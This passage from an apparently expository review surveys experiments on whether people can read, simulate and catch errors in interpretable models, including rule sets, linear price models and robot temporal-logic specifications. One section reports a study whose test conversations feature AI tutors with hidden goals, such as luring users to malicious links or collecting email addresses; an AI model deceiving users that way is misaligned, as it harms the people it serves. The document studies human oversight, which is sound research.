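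The questions also seem to have avoided the main weakness of rule sets, which is that two rules can fit the same person and give different answers. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a certain level. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index above that level fits both. The model uses whichever rule scored better on the training data, but the printed rules don't include those scores. Across their datasets, either a tie-break or the default answer decided between 14% and 22% of cases. A reader who applies each rule as printed could get some of these cases wrong.

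### What slows readers down

Rule sets also vary in how hard they are to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, ran six experiments to find out which kinds of complexity matter most. The rules described either the food that aliens like or the medicines that suit them, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had the rules in view and answered three types of question:

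- *Simulation*: what would the model recommend for this alien?
- *Verification*: does a given recommendation agree with the rules?
- *Counterfactual*: would the answer change if one fact about the alien were different?

The experimenters varied the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts in it and how often the relevant conditions recurred. The table shows how much each addition slowed people who answered correctly.

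| Addition | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more option in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both domains, lines and options in one, and repetition in neither. Lage and colleagues point out that designers have worked to reduce repetition between rules, although length and new concepts seem to matter more.

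Lage and colleagues also found that people were slower when a rule used a name for a concept instead of writing out its conditions. In the bank example, a designer could define a "stranger" as a payee who is neither approved nor familiar, and then write "hold if the payee is a stranger and the money is going abroad". In the experiment, people were about 13 seconds faster with medicines, and 8 seconds faster with food, when the conditions were written out in full. This suggests that predicate invention in ILP could slow readers down, though the names in the experiment were unfamiliar, and a name like "parent" might save time. Lage and colleagues suggest testing familiar concepts, and concepts that appear more often in the rules.

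None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The experimenters had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think participants therefore spent longer on harder questions instead of making more mistakes. An overseer with a fixed time for each case might make more mistakes. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about 80% lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions. This matters for fairness checks, where an overseer might ask whether the output would change if the person were of another race or sex.

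These results come from people who were fairly good at logic. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk but analysed only 367, mainly because over half failed the practice questions. Many of those excluded might have struggled even with short rule sets.

### Rules or weights?

A readable model can use weights instead of rules. It multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and chooses an answer based on whether the total is above or below zero. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared this kind of model with small decision trees in an experiment with 340 people. Another 300 had failed a simple comprehension check.

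Participants saw a tree, a set of weights or a mixture of the two, and tried to predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. In some trials they could see the explanation, and in others they had to remember it. They then tried to change the AI's answer by altering one input. The table shows three comparisons in which trees and weights differed significantly.

| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
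| Predict the answer for mushrooms, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the answer for wines, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the answer for wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% on the prediction tasks. Neither the tree nor the weights worked better throughout. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree suited the mushrooms because the mushroom inputs combine in less regular ways and because that tree was slightly smaller. Without the tree in view, people's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wines. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

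To explain the results, the researchers built a computer model of a reader, called CoXAM. It stores each weight, or each part of a tree, as a separate memory. How easily a memory comes back depends on its activation,

*A* = ln(Σ 1/√*t*) − *m* + noise,

where *t* is the time since each past use and *m* is the number of mismatches with what the reader is trying to recall. Ignoring mismatches and noise, a threshold that someone used 4 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.1) = −0.5. One used only once, 100 seconds ago, has ln(0.1) = −2.3, and may fall below the level needed for recall.

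This helps to explain why trees are hard to remember. In CoXAM, following a tree from memory means recalling the input, the threshold and where the branch leads at each question, then the answer at the end. A path with three questions therefore takes ten recalls. If each succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. With a linear model, someone who forgets one weight can often still judge from the others whether the total is above zero.

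CoXAM chooses between ways of reasoning by taking each one's chance of being right and subtracting a penalty for the time it takes. Its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 across the 12 conditions of the prediction task, and at 0.72 when people had to change the answer. But the researchers had first adjusted CoXAM to fit each participant's answers in the same trials, so these correlations are weaker evidence than correctly predicting how new people would perform.

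The AI in this experiment was a neural network, and the trees and weights were post-hoc explanations that agreed with it on 90% of the chosen cases. Someone who applied an explanation perfectly would therefore have scored about 90% on prediction. The mismatch probably lowered scores more when people tried to change the network's answer, because that answer may not change at the tree's thresholds. People might do much better at this task if the tree were the model itself.

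### Which forms people prefer

A form can be popular even if people cannot use it to work out what a model will do. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with formulas for predicting loan defaults and fraud, and simplified them in several ways. In one of their examples, the risk that a credit card holder will default is proportional to

utilisation^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4,

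where utilisation is the share of the credit limit in use. They turn such a formula into three simpler forms:

- A *directional rule* predicts default when utilisation is high, employment is short and age is low.
- A *scorecard* gives 5 points for high utilisation, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age, and flags anyone with at least 6.
- A *tally* counts the conditions that hold and flags anyone who meets at least two.

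The researchers showed all four forms, including the formula, to 36 people. When asked how a condition affected the prediction, people gave correct answers 92% to 100% of the time. The question only required them to know the direction of an effect, and the scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the forms well.

Preferences varied by profession. People in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and a scorecard or tally in 29%. Researchers in AI and machine learning chose a scorecard or tally in 72% of cases and the directional rule in 18%. These percentages are rough because the groups had only 14 and 20 people.

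Each favourite has a serious drawback. The directional rule does not specify how high utilisation has to be, so readers cannot work out from its wording what the output would be for a borderline applicant. They can work this out with scorecards and tallies, but those predicted much less well. On a measure of how well a model picks out rare cases in the loan data, the shortened formula scored 0.885, the directional rule 0.642, the scorecard 0.329 and the tally 0.300. Random guessing would score about 0.10. Participants did not see these figures. Lumadjeng and colleagues used fixed cut-offs for "high" and "low", so a purpose-built scorecard could do better.

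Some studies collect only ratings. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicts the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. They showed 30 people the model's rules for four patients, along with a chart and a list that ranked the factors involved. On five-point scales, people rated the rules significantly less interpretable and less useful than either the chart or the list. Ratings from AI experts and other participants did not differ significantly.

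These ratings do not show that people understood the chart or the list better, since nobody had to predict an output or answer a factual question. In the example list, "never smoker" has a weight of 77%, but the list doesn't show whether never having smoked raised or lowered the patient's risk. A later paper, *Lightweight Structure-Aware Explanations for Rule-Based Models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution. People again rated explanations based on the paper's own weighting method above the raw rules, even though counting how often an input appears in the rules reflected the model's behaviour more faithfully than that method did.

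In *Human-Centered Design Requirements for Clinical Decision Support in Cardiac Surgery Perfusion*, participants preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or counterfactuals. The researchers caution that it is still unclear whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

### Conflicts and redundancy in the rules

Even a careful reader may struggle to work out what a set of rules implies. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) used automated logic to look for two problems in models produced by standard machine-learning software, in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*.

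One problem is negative overlap, where a possible case fits two rules with different outcomes, like the €5,000 payment earlier. In rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different outcomes overlapped. The sets had 175 rules on average, so a reader would have thousands of pairs to check. In models from another tool, Boomer, the figure was 99%, but Boomer combines the votes of many overlapping rules by design. These percentages include overlaps on cases that are logically possible but may never occur, so real cases may produce conflicts less often.

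The other problem is redundancy. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its rule already implies it, as "over €1,000" implies "over €500" in a rule that requires both. It is globally redundant if removing it would only add cases that other rules already give the same outcome. In the bank's tree, for example, the lower path to "hold" requires a payment of €1,000 or less, but the bank would also hold a larger payment to the same payee. The rule set leaves this condition out.

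Siala and colleagues found global redundancy in every classification tree they could analyse within an hour from scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. On average, 33% of the conditions in these trees were redundant. Software that searches for the best possible tree also produced some trees with redundancy, and in those an average of 10% of the conditions were redundant. Deleting one redundant condition can make another necessary, so it isn't always possible to remove them all.

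Redundancy does not make a prediction wrong, but it can mislead someone who wants to know why the model made it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No Silver Bullet*, give an example with five yes-or-no inputs, here called A to E:

1. If neither A nor B holds, answer no.
2. Otherwise, if A and B hold but C does not, answer yes.
3. Otherwise, if A, B, C, D and E all hold, answer yes.
4. Otherwise, if A and B hold but D does not, answer yes.
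5. Otherwise, if A and B hold but E does not, answer yes.
6. Otherwise, answer no.

When all five inputs hold, line 3 applies. A and B are enough to get its answer, although all five seem to be needed. If C fails, line 2 gives the same answer, and if D or E fails, lines 4 and 5 do. Someone could read line 3 correctly and still wrongly expect the answer to change without C.

Finding such a minimal reason for a rule list's answer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Siala and colleagues conclude that people cannot realistically be expected to find these reasons by hand in typical models. They did not test any readers, and people could manage short lists like the one above. Siala and colleagues also prove that the problem is easy for a rule set with no negative overlap and no redundancy, because the conditions in the rule that applies are then exactly the ones that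 matter. The software could remove some of the redundancy and warn of conflicts before anyone reads the rules.

### Reading too much into a rule

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) with 200 people and two readable models, a decision tree and a weighted formula. Participants saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a picture of which inputs lead to which answers, a ranking of the inputs by importance, and a small change that would alter the answer. For each, they judged one statement about something the explanation showed and another about something it left open. For example, learning that a higher income would get a loan approved does not reveal whether income is the most important input.

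People understood the picture and the ranking best, but also over-interpreted them most often. They had more trouble understanding the model itself, but read less into it. People who misread what an explanation left unspecified were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. Neither a test limited to what an explanation shows nor a survey about clarity would detect this problem.

Psychology suggests more specific ways in which people might misread rules. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2021), in *A Review of Possible Effects of Cognitive Biases on Interpretation of Rule-Based Machine Learning Models*, discuss twenty biases and related effects. Several bear directly on oversight:

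- *Conjunction fallacy*: people sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Extra conditions may therefore make a rule seem more plausible, even though it covers fewer cases.
- *Misunderstanding of "and"*: people may take "customers who are new and abroad" to include everyone who is new and everyone who is abroad.
- *Insensitivity to sample size*: a rule that was right in all of five cases may seem more reliable than one that was right in 95 of 100.
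- *Confirmation bias*: people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so they may accept a rule too easily if it agrees with them.
- *Confusion of the inverse*: people mix up the chance of fraud given that a rule applies with the chance that the rule applies given fraud.

The last of these can lead to large errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a rule covers 80 of them along with 320 honest payments. The rule catches 80% of the fraud, but only 20% of the payments it covers are fraudulent. An overseer who mistook the first figure for the second would trust the rule far too much.

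Kliegr and colleagues also propose remedies, such as showing how many cases support each rule. Their review applies findings from general psychology to machine-learned rules, and they call for experiments to measure how strongly each bias affects people who read such rules.

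## Catching a model's mistakes: the apartment price experiments

Most of the experiments so far tested whether people can understand a correct rule or predict what a model will do. An overseer also has to notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. In three of the four experiments, people who could see inside the model were worse at correcting its large errors, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

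### The same predictions, displayed in four ways

The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of its inputs whose weights are called coefficients. The simpler of two versions was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version had six more inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, with one exception described below. Each version explained 82% of the variation in prices.

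Four groups of participants each saw a different display of the model, with two or eight inputs and with the coefficients visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same eight facts about every apartment, even when the model used only two. Only the display varied among the four groups with a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, all US workers on Mechanical Turk. They practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

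Ten of the new apartments were typical, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. This is the exception, where the eight-input model's price was about $90,000 lower. The researchers made up the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the formula above would give about $800,000, so the two extra bathrooms added about $700,000.

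The researchers measured three abilities:

| Ability | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Distance between the model's price and the person's guess of it | Small |
| Following the model on typical apartments | Distance between the model's price and the person's own estimate | Small |
| Error detection on odd apartments | Distance between the model's price and the person's own estimate | Large |

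Suppose someone expects the model to price the three-bathroom apartment at $1.2 million, sees that it predicts $1.5 million, and then gives $1.3 million as their own estimate. Their simulation error is $300,000, and they have corrected the model by $200,000.

### Easier to predict, harder to correct

People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were the best at simulating it. Average simulation error differed by up to $129,000 between groups. But people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at simulation than people who saw none.

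On typical apartments, people followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one (p = 0.5). People shown a model were more accurate than the group without one, but less accurate than the model itself, so they would have done better to copy it. The display had little effect on the accuracy of the final estimates, with a difference of at most about $16,000 between the groups, or roughly 1% of the average price.

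On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less (p = 0.003). Those who saw the two-input version estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's price. The harm was modest. An analysis of variance in an earlier version of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' paper implies that visible coefficients reduced the average correction by about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

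The results for the two-bathroom apartment are harder to interpret. Seeing the model's coefficients made people's estimates of the sale price less accurate (p < 0.001) but did not significantly affect how far those estimates were from the model's price. One would expect both to change, because an estimate between the sale price and the model's price can only get closer to one by moving away from the other.

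The estimates for this apartment do provide clear evidence of over-reliance. People who saw any of the four displays were less accurate than people with no model, by about half a standard deviation. Hiding the coefficients therefore did not prevent over-reliance, although it may have reduced it.

People's reported confidence in a model did not reliably predict how closely they followed it. Those who saw the two-input model's coefficients rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those with the hidden eight-input model, but did not follow it more closely.

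A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The main results were the same, but the harm on the three-bathroom apartment was larger relative to the price, at about $6,700 on a prediction of $150,000.

### Estimating first, and flagging odd apartments

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a score called weight of advice:

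|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

A score of 1 means adopting the model's price, and 0 means ignoring it. Someone who raises their estimate from $1 million to $1.3 million after seeing a prediction of $1.5 million scores 0.6.

The researchers asked for all the first estimates in advance because some people in a pilot had apparently learned the model's formula and begun to use it themselves. In the pilot, people saw the model after each estimate, and those who could see two coefficients soon gave first estimates closer to the model's price for apartments whose predictions they had not yet seen. Michie's ultra-strong criterion calls for this kind of learning, but it also leads people to adopt the model's errors.

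The planned comparison again found no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one (p = 0.2). But the fuller analysis in the paper's earlier version found that people who saw coefficients gave the model more weight overall (p = 0.001). They scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.55 for people with the hidden two-input model. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients had instead strayed slightly further from the model on typical apartments (p = 0.016). So visible coefficients may affect how closely people follow a model, but not in a consistent direction.

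The harm to error detection disappeared in the third experiment. The fourth tested a possible reason. It had 800 participants, used only the two-input model and did not ask anyone to guess the model's predictions. Half the participants saw a red message above each odd apartment about its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a second message below with a request to take this into account.

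The table shows how much less people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the coefficients. The gaps are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People compared | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 | < 0.001 |
| 3. Own estimates first | 802 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
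| 4. No message | 397 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| 4. Message about the odd apartment | 403 | 0.00 | 0.996 |

The fourth experiment also had an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The gap there was 0.35 without the message and about 0.16 with it, though the smaller gap could be chance (p = 0.10). The message may therefore have reduced the harm without removing it. It also helped people correct the model in general, by about a third of a standard deviation on both odd apartments.

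The evidence for estimating first is weaker than the evidence for the message, because the researchers did not randomly assign who estimated first. The third experiment also had fewer practice apartments and showed people every apartment twice, and either change could have affected how much they noticed.

### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to information overload, in which the coefficients distract people from the facts about the apartment and make them less likely to notice that it has three bathrooms. A message pointing out the bathrooms solves the problem. The explanation also fits the results for typical apartments, where people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at simulating the model, followed it least and made the least accurate estimates.

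Information overload explains the results for the odd apartments less well. If too many numbers were the problem, eight coefficients should have done more harm than two. But in the first two experiments, the people whose estimates were closest to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment were those who saw two. The researchers suggest that anchoring contributed, because these people had just guessed the model's price fairly accurately and could still see their guess when they gave their own estimate. However, when the fourth experiment removed the guess, the harm remained, even though people saw only two coefficients and a fixed subtraction.

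Another possibility is that the coefficients made the price look justified. A person who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each can follow the sum to $1.5 million and may accept it because the arithmetic is right. The message could have helped these people too, because it told them what was odd and asked them to adjust for it. The researchers did not record what people looked at or why they chose their estimates. Asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would help separate the explanations, because people persuaded by the arithmetic would know the number and overloaded people often would not.

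If overload is the cause, hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them might be enough, as the researchers propose. But if people find the sum persuasive, those who ask to see it would still risk missing the model's mistakes. The researchers also suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. In the experiment, the message appeared on every odd apartment and never on a typical one, because the researchers already knew which was which. A real detector would miss some unusual cases and raise false alarms, and people might learn to ignore it.

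### How far the results apply

The experiments were large, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so the main findings are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the range of conditions was narrow. The participants were members of the public who did one short session for a flat fee, so they lost no money by missing an error. All the odd apartments exposed the same flaw in the model, the high price it put on an extra bathroom. People with the two-input model could also see six facts that it ignored, which might have given them a reason to distrust it even when it was right.

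Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with property experts, or with rule lists or logic programs. The results could be different, because an estate agent would know what a third bathroom is worth, and a rule that mentioned bathrooms might draw attention to them. The nearest evidence on specialists is a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that it found data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools. One of these builds generalized additive models, which are readable models that add up a separate contribution from each input. Expertise in machine learning may therefore not be enough to prevent over-reliance, though expertise in the task might still help.

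The researchers themselves benefited from being able to read the model. They saw that it assigned an unreasonable value to extra bathrooms and used this to design the odd apartments. Their task, which the participants never had, was to find weaknesses before anyone used the model. This is closer to validation than to checking one prediction at a time.

### What readers have to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a formal argument for why readers need outside knowledge to catch a model's errors. For a case *x*, let *f(x)* be the right answer and *g(x)* the model's answer. The model's error is

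*z(x)* = 1 if *f(x)* ≠ *g(x)*, and 0 otherwise.

The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation comes from the model, so it can teach people about *g*. It can help them simulate the model, for example.
2. The model already gives the best answer it can from the information it contains. An explanation of *g* therefore adds nothing about *f* for a new case.
3. If the question has only two possible answers, anyone who knows the model's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. Detecting the error is then as hard as answering the question.
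4. So an explanation can improve people's grasp of *f* or *z* only in combination with what they already know or believe about the task, which Chen and colleagues call their intuitions.

People with an explanation can therefore outperform both the model and unaided people only if they bring such intuitions, because beating the model requires knowing something that its answer does not already reflect.

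In the apartment experiments, the coefficients show that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, but recognizing that this is too much requires some idea of what a third bathroom is worth in a small apartment. By contrast, participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments on food and medicines for aliens could work out what the rules recommended, but could not have learned from studying them whether a recommendation was bad for the alien.

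On this argument, people need knowledge to catch a model's mistakes, but having it isn't enough. Participants who saw no model gave lower prices for the odd apartments, so participants in general seem to have known enough to doubt the model's price. Many of those who saw the model did not use that knowledge. A readable model could help by prompting people to compare a stated coefficient with what they know, and Chen and colleagues accept that explanations can sometimes activate intuitions in this way.

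Step 2 is an assumption that does not hold for every readable model. A reader who knows nothing about banking could still notice that two rules give opposite answers for the same payment. The reader would then know that the model has a defect, but not which answer is right.

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on the role of intuitions. They describe these experiments as supporting evidence rather than a direct test of the theory. Participants agreed with a model more often when the experiment removed their intuitions about the task, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The second result fits the confirmation bias that Kliegr and colleagues warned about.

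### Suggestions from a language model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on over-reliance. It tested whether people and AI together could outperform either alone on questions about facts, science, long texts and deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. The AI was the language model GPT-5-mini, which is not a readable model. In one condition, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

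The researchers tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, since human help should be most useful there. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| Questions | Without help | With the AI's two answers | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer was right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points | 0.006 |
| AI's own answer was wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points | 0.213 |

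When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, though this was sometimes the right choice because the AI's second suggestion was correct. Overall, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%, but most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions.

Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as over-reliance. The adoption rate supports this, but the accuracy figures are less clear. On questions the AI got wrong, people did no worse than they did without help, and those questions were harder for them to begin with, so a smaller gain would be expected. Given the margins of error, the difference between the two gains could also be chance. The participants were not experts. Because no group saw the answers without explanations, the study cannot show whether the explanations increased or reduced over-reliance.

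Unaided people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the full set of questions. Using confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the human one raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not help to identify its errors.

People also had the most to contribute on those questions. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. People were right slightly more often than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%), and the two made different mistakes. People noticed when the tutor was trying to get someone's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats such as disguised links.

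Xu and colleagues tried to make better use of human judgement by having the AI break each question into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This worked well for some factual questions but failed on every deception question in the test. In one conversation, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a gardening lesson. The AI produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

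## Checking a robot's rules before it acts: the temporal logic experiment

In the apartment experiments, people checked a model one prediction at a time. But someone who approves a robot's rules before it moves has to consider everything the rules allow. Robotics researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Many also call these rules readable. Two experiments have tested whether people can use them for validation.

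### One formula in English

Signal temporal logic deals with quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or speed. Two of its operators are enough here:

- G[a,b], read "always": the condition holds at every moment from time a to time b.
- F[a,b], read "eventually": the condition holds at least once between those times.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, quote a formula that a computer learned from data. With "and", "or" and "not" in place of the symbols, it reads:

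```
(A and B) or (not A and C)

A = G[470,491](z < 1.69)
B = G[473,490](v_y >= 3.31)
C = F[473,491](y < 10.54)
```

In English, a robot can satisfy the formula in two ways. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from time 473 to 490. In the second, z reaches 1.69 at some point from time 470 to 491 and y is below 10.54 at least once from time 473 to 491. The translation is exact, but a reader can't tell from it whether a robot that obeys the formula will hit anything.

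### A claim that researchers rarely test

Siu and colleagues think researchers call such formulas interpretable because, unlike neural networks, they are fairly short and most of their numbers have a meaning. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to people.

To check the evidence for the claim, Siu and colleagues searched a database for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 they found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications, meaning rules written in a precise logical language. Three of the 25 cited relevant social science, but none used it in their methods, and none had asked anyone besides the authors to interpret the specifications. The sample is small, but if more than about 11% of such papers had tested interpretability on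 other people, a random sample of 25 would probably have included one.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) still calls temporal logic "compact and interpretable", although its users don't work with the formulas. They only label example runs as acceptable or not and, when they can, answer questions in ordinary language. *SpecSyn* (2026) had 17 graduate students read specifications, but these were for computer programs, and the students only rated their clarity and accuracy.

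### Earlier evidence of misreading

Experiments on people with some training had already given reasons for doubt. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) tested whether people make the same logical errors in Z, a notation for describing software, as in ordinary language. According to Siu and colleagues, even trained computer scientists showed "matching bias", a tendency to treat a case as relevant because it repeats words from the rule. For example, to find violations of the rule "if the door is open, the alarm is on", a person should check the open doors and the silent alarms, but matching bias draws attention to the alarms that are on.

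Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, a related language without numerical time limits. They began the work after two of them attended a talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to the logic. The table shows how often people gave wrong answers when translating short statements.

| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
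|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 (57) | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers (29) | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 (11) | 24% | 47% |

These rates are probably higher than everyday error rates, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already exposed misconceptions. However, each question involved only one short statement.

Students had particular trouble with "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "no cookie until homework is done". In ordinary English, the homework might never get done, but in linear temporal logic the same sentence guarantees that it will. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 missed this kind of guarantee when they translated formulas into English. Others added a condition that isn't there, such as that the child has to get a cookie as soon as the homework is done.

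### Will these rules always win?

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to validate rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Most participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also recruited from groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who did not move. For each map and specification, participants chose one of three answers:

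- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that obeys it loses.

A simpler game shows what makes this hard. A robot starts at column 1, row 1, and has to reach column 8, row 1, within 30 steps. It loses if it comes within one square of a red player at column 5, row 5. The specification has two rules:

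1. Eventually, from time 0 to 30, the robot is at column 8, row 1.
2. Always, from time 0 to 20, the robot is below row 4.

A robot that walks straight along row 1 obeys both rules and wins. But a robot could instead wait at column 5, row 3, until time 20 and then step up into row 4, next to the red player. It would still have time to reach column 8 as rule 1 requires, so it would obey both rules and lose. That one losing path makes the specification invalid, even though the path along row 1 wins. Changing 20 to 30 in rule 2 makes the specification valid.

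After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 of 60 possible cases. They earned $5 plus about 67 cents for each right answer, with a bonus for the best scores. On average, they got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%. Guessing evenly among the three answers would average 33%, and always answering "valid" would average 50%, because half the specifications were valid. Participants may have scored below 50% only by chance, but they clearly gained little from reading the rules.

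### A bias towards approval

Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right on specifications that let blue lose, by 1.12. This difference matters more for safety than the average does.

The second figure somewhat overstates the bias, because someone guessing among three possible answers would be wrong more often than right. But guessing would also produce mostly wrong answers on valid specifications, and participants got most of those right. A tendency to approve explains both results. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The effect resembles over-reliance on a model's predictions, except that here nobody had recommended an answer.

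They also reanalysed answers from Greenman and colleagues' study, in which people judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better overall but also had more difficulty when the correct answer was no.

Participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so confidence was almost useless as a warning sign. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. They also scored somewhat higher, but familiarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in participants' ranks (a correlation of 0.279). Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods do not necessarily practise checking specifications by hand.

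Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the researchers detected no effect of format on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors. The researchers detected no effect of complexity either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on more complex specifications. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much longer ones that real robots need.

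The experiment had no control group that validated a black box, for instance by watching it play, so it can't show whether readable rules helped or hurt. The game was also new to everyone. Winning it was a stand-in for goals that people have to check because nobody can state them precisely enough for software, but software could have checked whether these rules guaranteed a win.

### Practice with feedback

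Siu then joined a second team to see whether more active study would help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, recruited 55 people for a similar game in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time as simply valid or invalid, and most belonged to one of three groups:

- A control group only read the specifications.
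- A practice group had to draw paths that obeyed the rules. They needed three winning paths before they could answer "valid", or one losing path before they could answer "invalid".
- A feedback group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Practice | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Practice with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

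Overall accuracy was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had at most 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the data are compatible with feedback raising accuracy by as much as 16 points or lowering it by 6.

The 65% accuracy can't be compared directly with the 45% in the first experiment, because guessing would now give 50%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, they knew it about 18% of the time in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Excluding people who gave up probably also raised accuracy in the second experiment. This time the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. The practice groups had to do more work to approve a specification than to reject one, which may have discouraged approval.

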